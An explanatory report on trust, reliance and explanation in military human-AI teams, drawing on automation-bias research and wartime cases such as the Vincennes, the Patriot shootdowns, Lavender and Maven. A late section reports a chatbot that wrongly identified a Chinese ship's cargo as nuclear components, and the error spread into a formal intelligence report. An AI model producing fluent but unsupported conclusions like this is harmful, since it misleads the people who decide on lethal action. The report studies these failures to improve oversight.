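# Explanation and calibrated trust in human-AI teams under combat stress and time pressure

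## What trust, reliance and explanation mean in a team of soldiers and AI

A military human-AI team consists of soldiers and one or more AI systems that advise them or act beside them. Researchers call such a system an agent, whether it is software or a robot. Soldiers often have to act on an agent's output before they can check it. Researchers study when soldiers rely on agents, when they should, and whether explaining an agent's reasoning can bring their reliance closer to what it should be.

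Suppose an operator in a command post is watching drone video near the end of a night shift. An AI agent draws a box around a truck and labels it a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 87 per cent. The truck will reach a line of trees in about twenty seconds. The operator can accept the identification and pass it on for a strike, or reject it. People in a farm lorry may die if she accepts a wrong identification, and the launcher may fire on her own side if she rejects a correct one.

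The scene is invented, but the arrangement exists. The US military's Maven Smart System, developed by Palantir, assigns confidence scores to potential targets and leaves the final go-ahead to a person, according to *War In The Time Of AI* (NDTV, 2026). Defense Department officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The average does not show how long any one person had, since many people can work on targets at once, but it does explain the worry raised at a September hearing in Washington and reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

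### The agents at issue

Some AI agents identify targets and threats, while others plan operations and routes. At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, planning software produced courses of action in less than a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of theirs were viable. *The Machine Staff* (2026), a War on the Rocks commentary on the trial, adds that the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand and that the exercise lasted two weeks. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution", and experienced planners still had to catch hidden assumptions that made some of the plans unworkable. The comparison therefore shows how fast software can plan once somebody has prepared the problem, but it is a poor guide to planning from raw, incomplete intelligence.

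Robotic vehicles and aircraft are another kind. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) describes supply convoys in which soldiers drive the lead truck and unmanned trucks follow, which RAND estimates would put 37 per cent fewer soldiers at risk. *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much* (Thorne, 2026) reports that in Ukraine, algorithms lock onto a target so that a drone can finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its operator. With these systems, the soldier decides when handing over the task and may not be able to take it back later.

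Finally, staff officers use assistants built on language models, the technology behind chatbots. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. They support staff work such as document-heavy planning and logistics.

An officer reading a drafted logistics plan may have an hour to check it, while the operator watching the truck has twenty seconds. The agent's form also matters. Konaev and colleagues point to evidence that trust develops differently depending on whether people deal with a robot, a virtual character or software embedded out of sight, so a result from one kind of agent may not hold for another.

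### Trust as an attitude, reliance as behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, gives the definition that best fits these cases. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Both conditions matter. If the operator could walk over to the truck and look under the tarpaulin, she would not need to trust anything. Konaev and colleagues define trust more narrowly, as confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its tasks, which leaves out the person's vulnerability.

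Reliance is the act of following an agent's advice or leaving a task to it. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of taking the risk. Lee and See objected that these definitions confuse trust with intention and behaviour. They borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may leave an agent she trusts unused because she has no time to engage it, or accept an answer from one she distrusts because twenty seconds is too short to find a better one. A log of accepted recommendations therefore records reliance, and is little evidence of trust unless one also knows the circumstances.

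One of those other things is self-confidence. Lee and See cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors lowered trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were surer of themselves, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Another is workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. The same review describes experiments in which people who had several tasks besides monitoring a highly reliable automated system tended to miss its failures, while people who only monitored it caught almost all of them. Researchers repeated the multitask experiment with experienced pilots and got the same pattern, so inexperience does not explain the missed failures.

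Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The operator has it when she sees the truck, understands what it is and expects it to disappear under the trees. She can still misjudge the agent, because judging it takes a mental model, which is a working idea of how the agent behaves that she uses to predict it. If she knows that this agent tends to confuse drainpipes on a flatbed with launch tubes, she knows where to look in the twenty seconds she has. A convoy driver needs the same sort of knowledge about the unmanned truck behind, such as what it will do when it meets an obstacle, an example given by Konaev and colleagues.

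### Relying too much and too little

The standard terms for inappropriate reliance predate current AI agents. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation. In a single decision, over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring correct advice.

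Lee and See give a civilian case of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators lost much of the benefit of automated controllers because they rejected them.

Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms cause much of the disuse of automation, and they traced these alarms to designers who had set the threshold without considering how rare the event was. When real threats are very rare, even a fairly accurate alarm will be false most of the times it sounds, and people who learn to ignore it are not being unreasonable. This is partly why the fourth term, abuse, is useful. It covers decisions by designers and managers to automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance, which Parasuraman and Riley hold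 promote both misuse and disuse. If nobody has given the operator a second source of evidence about the truck, her over-reliance began with the design of the system.

Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the habit of accepting a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Mosier and Skitka coined the term for the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) adopted this definition for the US Army Research Laboratory. The habit often does no harm, because the output is often right.

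Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment that closely resembles the operator's task. Students saw about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each, and about half of the photographs contained a camouflaged soldier. After each photograph, an automated aid indicated whether a soldier was "present" or "absent", and the students then made their own judgement with no time limit. The aid was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group. The students' error rate was .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right, and this tendency to over-rely on the aid did not depend on its reliability.

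In related experiments, the students gave their own answers before they saw the aid's. They then chose whether a small reward should depend on their own answers or on the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid did far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues read the contrast with the first experiment as indirect evidence of automation bias, in which people rely on advice only if they see it before they answer. The evidence is indirect because the order of the advice was not the only difference between the experiments. Students in the first experiment judged one picture at a time, while those in the later ones made a single choice about a batch of trials.

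### Why more trust is not the aim

Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", so the 81 per cent is not in itself a reason to make soldiers trust their agents more. They want calibration, a match between a person's trust and what the agent can do. An interface can raise trust without improving the agent. In one study they cite, pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

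Calibration has to be fine-grained to be useful. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Trust has good resolution when it changes in proportion to the agent's capability. It is specific when it applies to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system. An operator might rightly trust the agent with tanks in open desert but doubt it with trucks near a village at dusk. The kind of calibrated trust that matters in combat matches how dependable the agent is in the current situation. It should lead to appropriate reliance, which means following the agent when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

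To illustrate the difference, suppose an agent gives an operator 100 pieces of yes-or-no advice, 80 right and 20 wrong. She follows 72 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones.

| | Agent right (80) | Agent wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows | 72, correct decisions | 10, over-reliance |
| Operator overrides | 8, under-reliance | 10, correct decisions |

She made 82 correct decisions by following 72 pieces of good advice and overriding 10 pieces of bad advice. If she had followed the agent every time, she would have made 80. If she had told good advice from bad perfectly, following all 80 good pieces and overriding all 20 bad ones, she would have made 100. Her checking therefore gained two correct decisions out of a possible 20.

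She followed 82 per cent of the advice of an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time, so her reliance looks well calibrated overall. But she followed half of the wrong advice. She made 82 correct decisions, while someone who followed 82 pieces of advice picked at random would have made about 69. She therefore has some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much. More trust would not help her. If she trusted the agent completely, she would follow the 8 good pieces of advice she had rejected, but also the 10 bad ones.

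Whether her overrides help depends on how accurate the agent is. She overrode it 18 times and was right 10 times. If the agent were right 95 times in 100 and she still rejected a tenth of its good advice and half of its bad, she would make 88 correct decisions, seven fewer than if she had followed all of its advice. So as agents improve, a human check that doesn't improve can start to reduce the number of correct decisions. Lee and See's suggestion that automation should have the final authority over some time-critical decisions partly fits this result. But the Defense Department's principle, cited by Konaev and colleagues, is that humans are responsible for the outcomes of AI systems, and a person who approves everything meets that principle only weakly.

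The example has three limitations. It counts all errors equally, as Dzindolet and colleagues asked their students to do, although striking a farm lorry and missing a launcher cause different losses. Its advice is yes or no, so rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one, whereas an officer who rejects a bad route still has to find a good one. The cells also record whether the operator agreed with the agent, but not why. If she would have mistaken the lorry for a launcher without the agent, her error still counts as over-reliance.

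### What an explanation would have to add

An explanation is information about why an agent recommends or does something. It is one part of transparency, which is how much an interface shows of the agent's state, reasoning, expected results and uncertainty. The 87 per cent beside the truck is part of transparency but is not an explanation, because it doesn't show why the agent reached its conclusion. An explanation might, for example, highlight the long tube on the truck bed.

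Highlighting the tube could make the operator more confident in every identification, right or wrong. If so, it would move her towards always following the AI, and her correct decisions would fall from 82 to 80. The explanation helps only if it affects her differently when the AI is right than when it is wrong. For example, it might show her that the "tube" is a stack of pipes. If it helped her catch five more wrong identifications without making her reject any more right ones, she would reach 87 correct decisions.

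Explanations compete with other useful information for space on the operator's display. Lee and See recommend showing how an agent's past performance depends on the situation. A note that the agent often makes mistakes with trucks at dusk might help the operator as much as any account of its reasoning. Drawing on earlier work on decision aids, Lee and See also conclude that designers must fit the amount of supporting information to the time available for the decision. An explanation that takes thirty seconds to read is no use to an operator who has twenty seconds to decide. The evidence therefore needs to show whether an explanation can help the operator tell the agent's correct outputs from its errors in the time she has.

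## What investigations of wartime errors found

Investigators and journalists have reconstructed five wartime cases in which people acted on a wrong machine output or misread a correct one. In a naval battle in 1988 and in the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003, the operators believed they were about to be hit. In Gaza and in the 2026 war with Iran, the people involved worked in offices and were under pressure from a schedule. A commander can give an analyst another hour, which was not possible for a ship's crew that thought it was under air attack.

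The two older systems followed rules written by engineers instead of learning from data, but their crews faced the same problem as the operator with the truck.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down with some 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, is unusually good evidence because the ship's tapes recorded what its Aegis combat system measured and which buttons the operators pressed. Fogarty could therefore compare what the crew believed with what their displays showed.

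| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | What the sensors recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Aircraft at 900 feet | Detected it on radar |
| 06:50 | 40 | One brief military identification code | Reported an F-14 fighter and radioed warnings |
| 06:51 | 28 | Still climbing | Asked for permission to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 | Passing 10,000 feet, climbing | Captain held fire |
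| 06:53 | 15–16 | Still climbing | Reported a descent; captain decided to fire |
| 06:54:05 | about 10 | About 12,000 feet, climbing | Captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | Missiles hit |

The crew misidentified the aircraft because of a single signal. Throughout the flight the airliner's transponder, the radio that replies to identification requests, sent a code in Mode III, which civil aircraft use. Around 06:50 one operator's console also showed a code in Mode II, a military mode, and US intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s. The operator had to move the area he was interrogating by hand. It was still set on Bandar Abbas after the airliner had flown on, so he may have picked up a military aircraft at the airfield. The Mode II code never appeared again, but the crew kept calling the contact an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight,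 but nobody else in the ship's combat information centre questioned the identification.

The altitude error is harder to understand. A petty officer responsible for the air picture began to call out, and by the end was yelling, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, while the figures on his own console showed it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats had the same figures in front of him but didn't look at them before passing the reports on. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. Captain Will Rogers relied on that adviser. Rogers had his own display set to the gunboats, and the large screens he shared with his senior officers could not show altitude in real time.

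Seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and the decision to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, calculated that Rogers had known of a possible air threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to decide. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had fouled, and a full-rudder turn at 30 knots had made the ship heel sharply.

Fogarty concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. He had called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the tapes and the testimony diverged. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person already convinced of a story, here that an F-14 is attacking, rejects or misperceives data that do not fit it. This explanation fits the facts, but the specialists arrived at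 it after the event. They reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed, and nobody had measured the crew's stress during the battle.

The senior officers who endorsed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and he criticised the air adviser for omitting a check that needed only a quick look, but the U.S. Department of Defense told him to withdraw an administrative censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the correct altitude would have shown whether the aircraft was hostile, because an attacker could also have flown at 13,000 feet and sent a civil code. The aircraft had left a military airfield during a gunfight, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer warnings. If Crowe was right, a crew that had read every display correctly might still have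 fired.

Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, a charge that the investigators rejected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe mainly blamed Iran for starting the surface fight and letting an airliner fly into it. The strongest evidence that a crew could have done better comes from the American frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away. The *Sides* tracked the same aircraft, and its crew judged it non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. But the *Sides* was not fighting the gunboats, and the aircraft was not heading for it.

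The crew relied on one another and on a label that one of them had entered, not on advice from Aegis, which had given none. Crowe pointed out that the makers of Aegis had never claimed it could identify a type of aircraft, and that its sensor data were accurate. An explanation attached to the label, such as "one Mode II reply at 06:50, not repeated", might have helped, because it would have shown anyone who read it how little evidence there was that the aircraft was an F-14. The altitude error did not call for an explanation, because the correct number was on the console and somebody had to look at it. Crowe asked the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and to find a way of separating crucial information from the rest.

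Crist suggested a broader programme to test how stress affects the people who run such ships and to build measures of human effectiveness into battle simulations. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Tragedy Without Blame* said the Navy was likely to begin a study of this kind soon, and treated the plan as a tacit admission that things had gone wrong on board. The study became the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, which the Navy started in 1990. Its researchers developed training for warship crews, along with experimental displays that plotted changes in an aircraft's altitude. Much of what psychologists know about military decisions under time pressure traces back to that programme.

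### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot, a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, classified the objects it tracked, which Aegis could not do. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, in a third incident a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot attacked the battery, believing it was an enemy one.

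The crews saw little of the basis for a classification. According to MIT Technology Review, the screens at their control station displayed the computers' conclusions as icons. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) add that the screens were cluttered with defended areas, control zones and predicted intercept points, and sometimes showed false targets that simulator training had never prepared operators for.

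Britain's Ministry of Defence held its own inquiry into the loss of the Tornado and published a summary in 2004. It found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The inquiry also criticized the software's classification rule, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and was far broader than the threat from Iraq required.

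The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about the Patriot system as a whole. The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That arrangement suits a heavy missile attack, but in the Iraq war Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days.

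A crew could reasonably trust Patriot and still be badly wrong about a particular alarm. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, which makes it seem very reliable. But the Board's summary lists only eleven targets that Patriot fired at, the nine missiles and the two aircraft, so two of the eleven engagements were against friendly aircraft. When a target's label called for firing, the two-in-eleven rate was the one that mattered to the crew, and they would not have learned it from a month of uneventful flights overhead.

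Two other safeguards also failed. The system for identifying friendly aircraft "performed very poorly", and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it, because the fault had appeared in many training exercises. Patriot, airborne radar planes and Aegis ships also shared little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Poor preparation also contributed, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). For twelve years the Army had trained Patriot control officers mainly on ballistic missiles, and their skill at tracking everything else in the air had deteriorated.

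The fullest account of the crews' attitude is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems, describes operators who trusted the automation uncritically. He puts the responsibility largely on the Army and its contractors, who automated control of the system without working out what was left for people to do, then drilled crews in routines instead of teaching them to judge what they saw. Parasuraman and Riley would call this abuse of automation. Hawley is a knowledgeable witness, but we cannot tell from one expert's account how often crews accepted a label without thinking.

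Not everyone thought the crews' trust was the main problem. In the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol suggested that Patriot had misinterpreted the identification signals. He added that there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, because the Iraqi air force was grounded. The Board conceded that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

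An explanation of the Tornado's label would presumably have listed accurate features of its flight, such as speed and angle of descent, that matched the rule. A frightened crew with a minute to decide could easily have taken the list as confirmation of the label. They would have needed to know that the rule also fitted friendly jets returning home, and to have a second source, such as another unit's radar picture or a working identification signal.

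The Board recommended more operator involvement and control. However, Patriot stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth, and none did any damage. A crew that pauses to question every label may avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft like the Tornado, but it may also let a missile through.

### Lavender in Gaza

Over the following two decades armies began to use machine learning to find targets. The best-known account of its use in war is Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*, an investigation that the Israeli magazine +972 published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

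Officers had checked a sample of several hundred of these names by hand and found about 90 per cent correct. The army then approved wide use of the lists. After that, according to the officers, an analyst often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer said he had added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

These analysts said their superiors kept asking for more targets, and they met the demand by checking each one quickly. They were not facing an imminent enemy attack.

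The Israeli military denied the central claims, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides contradict each other on how much checking took place, the most important point here, and neither has published records that would let an outsider decide. The officers' agreement with one another is some evidence for their account, but six people cannot speak for every unit. Rules that require an independent examination also do not show that analysts carried one out.

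If the officers are right, the check could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman marked as a target. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the system had erred, but a man it had wrongly marked would pass. If an analyst reviewed 50 names in a day and one in ten was wrong, as in the sample, five names would be wrong. If all five belonged to men, the check would catch none of them.

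Abraham's sources also said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who had come to own a militant's old phone. If Lavender had listed its reasons for marking a phone's new owner, even an accurate list could have misled an analyst, because it might have included years of calls between the previous owner and known fighters. To find the error, the analyst would have had to establish who was using the phone, which takes far longer than 20 seconds. An explanation might have helped more with a relative or a police officer, because the analyst might have noticed that the reasons were weak. Even then, the analyst would have needed time to read it and permission to reject the target.

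### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. By 21 September 2026 the Pentagon had not published its investigation. Most of what is known about it comes from the Los Angeles Times article *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, for which officials involved in the inquiry spoke to reporters on condition of anonymity.

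The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the US database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that the school was separate from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. According to Bloomberg, one analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

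Staff entered the old entry into the Maven Smart System with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and is used between the collection of raw intelligence and the later human reviews. The officials said some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials could not say why.

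The staff were short of time because Washington wanted an overwhelming opening attack. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. However, the schedule explains only why nobody caught the mistake at the end, because the entry had been wrong for almost nine years and nobody had been rushed for most of that time.

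The officials described an accumulation of small failures, including the old data, the rushed planning, too much reliance on AI, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required. The officials did not know whether a reviewer would have raised concerns, and their account does not show how much each failure contributed.

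Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. They added that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from the contract terms.

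Palantir's answer may be correct about the contract, but it does not explain the staff's mistake. The staff had a wrong mental model of the agent and wrongly treated the absence of a warning as evidence that a person or system had checked the site. This form of automation bias is easy to overlook because it did not involve accepting a false statement about the school's age or use.

Explaining why Maven had recommended the site would probably have made matters worse. The explanation would have been that the database listed a Revolutionary Guard naval facility and that such facilities had high priority. Both statements were true, and together they would have made the strike on a school seem justified. It could have helped to show analysts the date when someone had last compared the entry with an image, or a notice that Maven did not check the age of entries. Either might have led an analyst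 to check the satellite pictures, the only source that could show the playground.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions that review the underlying intelligence again, look for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter, who says they have already caught some anomalies. Maven now comes closer to doing what staff had wrongly believed it did. Whether their reliance on it is now more appropriate depends on how many stale entries the new functions miss, and nobody has published a figure. If staff respond by looking at fewer images themselves, the entries the functions miss will get even less scrutiny than before.

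The dispute over responsibility extends well beyond the software. United Nations investigators found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, that this failure "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump first suggested that Iran was to blame, then said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. The Pentagon says only that the incident remains under investigation.

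### The report on a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring, during the same war, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September 2026. According to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and incorrectly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

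The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that officers who received the report saw the kind of document they were used to trusting. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely, found the mistake and called off the operation.

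Nobody has said how much time the analyst had. Some older intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, told CNN that the technology had put analysts under pressure to produce and distribute intelligence faster, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story. Several sources thought young analysts in particular were used to these tools and more likely to trust them without enough questioning. This is an impression, since nobody compared how younger and older analysts check their work.

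There has been no public investigation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources, and the many articles that followed repeat its report, adding detail but no independent confirmation. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, which produced the manifest intelligence, answered CNN's questions, so the episode has been neither disputed nor officially confirmed. According to CNN's sources, as reported in The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, comparable errors had happened before, and the military has no common guidelines for catching them. Another source, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or fratricide.

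If the analyst had asked the chatbot to explain its answer, the reply might have made him or her more confident in it even if it was wrong, because a language model can justify a false answer as fluently as a true one. A reference to the exact line of the manifest or the exact intercept would have been more useful, because the analyst could have opened the original and checked the chatbot's claim against it. The officials who stopped the operation made a similar check when they went back to the intelligence.

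The second use of AI did separate harm. The analyst knew that the claim had come from a chatbot, but the commanders had a document that looked like any other, so they could not calibrate their trust in an agent they did not know was involved. A label would have helped them more than an explanation, because it would have given them a reason to ask for the sources before they sent up the aircraft.

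### What incidents cannot establish

Investigators work backwards from a known disaster, and hindsight affects what they see. Fogarty had tapes, weeks of work and the knowledge that the aircraft was an airliner, which make the rising altitude figure on the air adviser's console look like the most important number in the room. On the day, it was one of many numbers on a ship that was turning hard and firing at boats. If the aircraft had been an F-14, the adviser would have neglected the same check, and probably nobody would have mentioned it.

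Failures to fire in self-defense also tend to be overlooked. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS *Stark* by mistake. In response, the Navy made clear to its captains that they need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rogers was operating under those revised rules fourteen months later. Someone who studied only the *Vincennes* might conclude that crews should wait longer before firing, the opposite of the lesson they might draw from the *Stark* alone.

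Secrecy limits the evidence in every case, but to different degrees. The Pentagon blacked out names and intelligence in the Fogarty report but left the timeline. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of a classified study. For Lavender, Minab and the Chinese ship, the public has to rely on people who spoke anonymously, some of whom may have had reasons to blame the software, the staff cuts or their superiors. Palantir has a commercial reason to blame the data. These accounts may still be true, but a detail such as what Central Command's staff expected of Maven rests on a few people's word. Even if the Pentagon publishes its report, the report may not explain how the staff formed those expectations.

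Nobody counted the errors that people caught, either. The Chinese ship became news because officials stopped the operation so late. If another analyst had opened the manifest on the first morning and deleted a false answer, CNN would have had nothing to report. In the table of 100 pieces of advice, almost all of these incidents would fall in the cell where the agent was wrong and the operator followed it. Without counts for the other three cells, nobody can calculate how often soldiers over-rely on agents, or whether they under-rely on them more often.

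Investigations of wartime errors almost never have a comparison case. Testing whether an explanation would have saved the school in Minab would require the same staff, deadline and stale entry, with and without the explanation. The *Sides* comes closest, because its crew watched the same aircraft at the same moment as the crew of the *Vincennes* and judged it correctly, but the two ships faced different danger and their crews worked differently. Removing the agent would not have guaranteed a better result. In August 2021, years before Maven became central to American targeting, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification.

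## How combat differs from commercial use of AI

Experiments can show how far fear or a deadline changes a person's reliance on an agent, while wartime incidents cannot because they lack comparison cases. But many experiments test civilians on civilian tasks. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, warns in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the Army cannot assume lessons from civilian studies or commercial products will carry over to the battlefield. He argues that academic studies cannot reproduce extreme fatigue, sustained danger, failing communications and constant life-and-death decisions.

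Some of the civilian findings may hold in combat and others may not, depending on which features of combat would change them. Hay doesn't claim that the findings are wrong.

### The Army's argument

Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory made the best-known case that combat is different. In *The artificial becomes real* (Kott, 2018), he argued that the Army should pay for its own AI research because companies were solving other problems, even though industry was spending an estimated 20 to 50 billion dollars a year, at least a hundred times as much as the Army. Companies were optimising self-driving cars for orderly streets with rules, while the Army needed machines for chaotic, rubble-filled cities. Commercial machine learning also depended on large, accurate, well-labelled data sets. Soldiers might have only a few observations of a new enemy weapon, and the enemy might have faked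 some of those.

Kott (2018), in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things*, added that combat limits the computing power available to an agent. A commercial system can send heavy computation to a distant data centre, but an enemy will interfere with a battlefield network, so an agent there often has to rely on the small processor it carries.

Some of Kott's argument is out of date. He thought commercial question-answering systems could not sustain a meaningful dialogue with soldiers and that developers had little interest in military problems. Language models now hold long conversations, and the Pentagon offers its staff models from three of the largest AI companies. His points about deception and jamming have held up better because they depend on what the enemy does. He was also defending a research budget, which gave him a reason to stress the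 differences between combat and commercial use.

The larger problem is that Kott's argument is mostly about how well machines work. Soldiers should trust an agent less in combat if it is less dependable there, but they may still form and lose trust in the same way as drivers or doctors. His colleague Brandon Perelman discussed users more directly in the U.S. Army's *Researchers improve human-AI interaction for combat vehicles* (2020). He said that people who use self-driving cars already find it hard to tell why the AI fails, and that rough terrain, obscured sensors and an active opponent will compound the problem. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, also warned that soldiers under extreme physical and mental stress may behave differently from people observed in milder conditions, a claim psychologists can test.

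### What stress does to judgement

Stress narrows attention. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes "attentional tunneling", in which a stressed person concentrates on the apparent source of the stress and notices less of everything else. Someone alarmed by a fraudulent email may study its text and miss the suspicious address above it. Similarly, the operator watching the truck might fix on the words "rocket launcher" and miss the farmyard the truck has just left. Narrow attention can also help if the person focuses on the right thing.

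People under stress also consider fewer options and hold more firmly to their initial choice, according to *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making*, a review from the Dutch research organisation TNO (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026). When an agent gives its assessment first, the initial choice may be the agent's. If the agent labels an object a launcher, an operator who would otherwise have considered whether it was a crane or a load of pipes may consider only whether she agrees.

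*Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* cites a meta-analysis in which acute stress impaired working memory, which holds the facts a person is using at the moment, and the ability to switch between ways of thinking. Stressed people also found it harder to ignore irrelevant information, but they got better at holding back a response. If that pattern held in combat, a frightened gunner might fail to work out that he should hold fire, even if he were able to do so.

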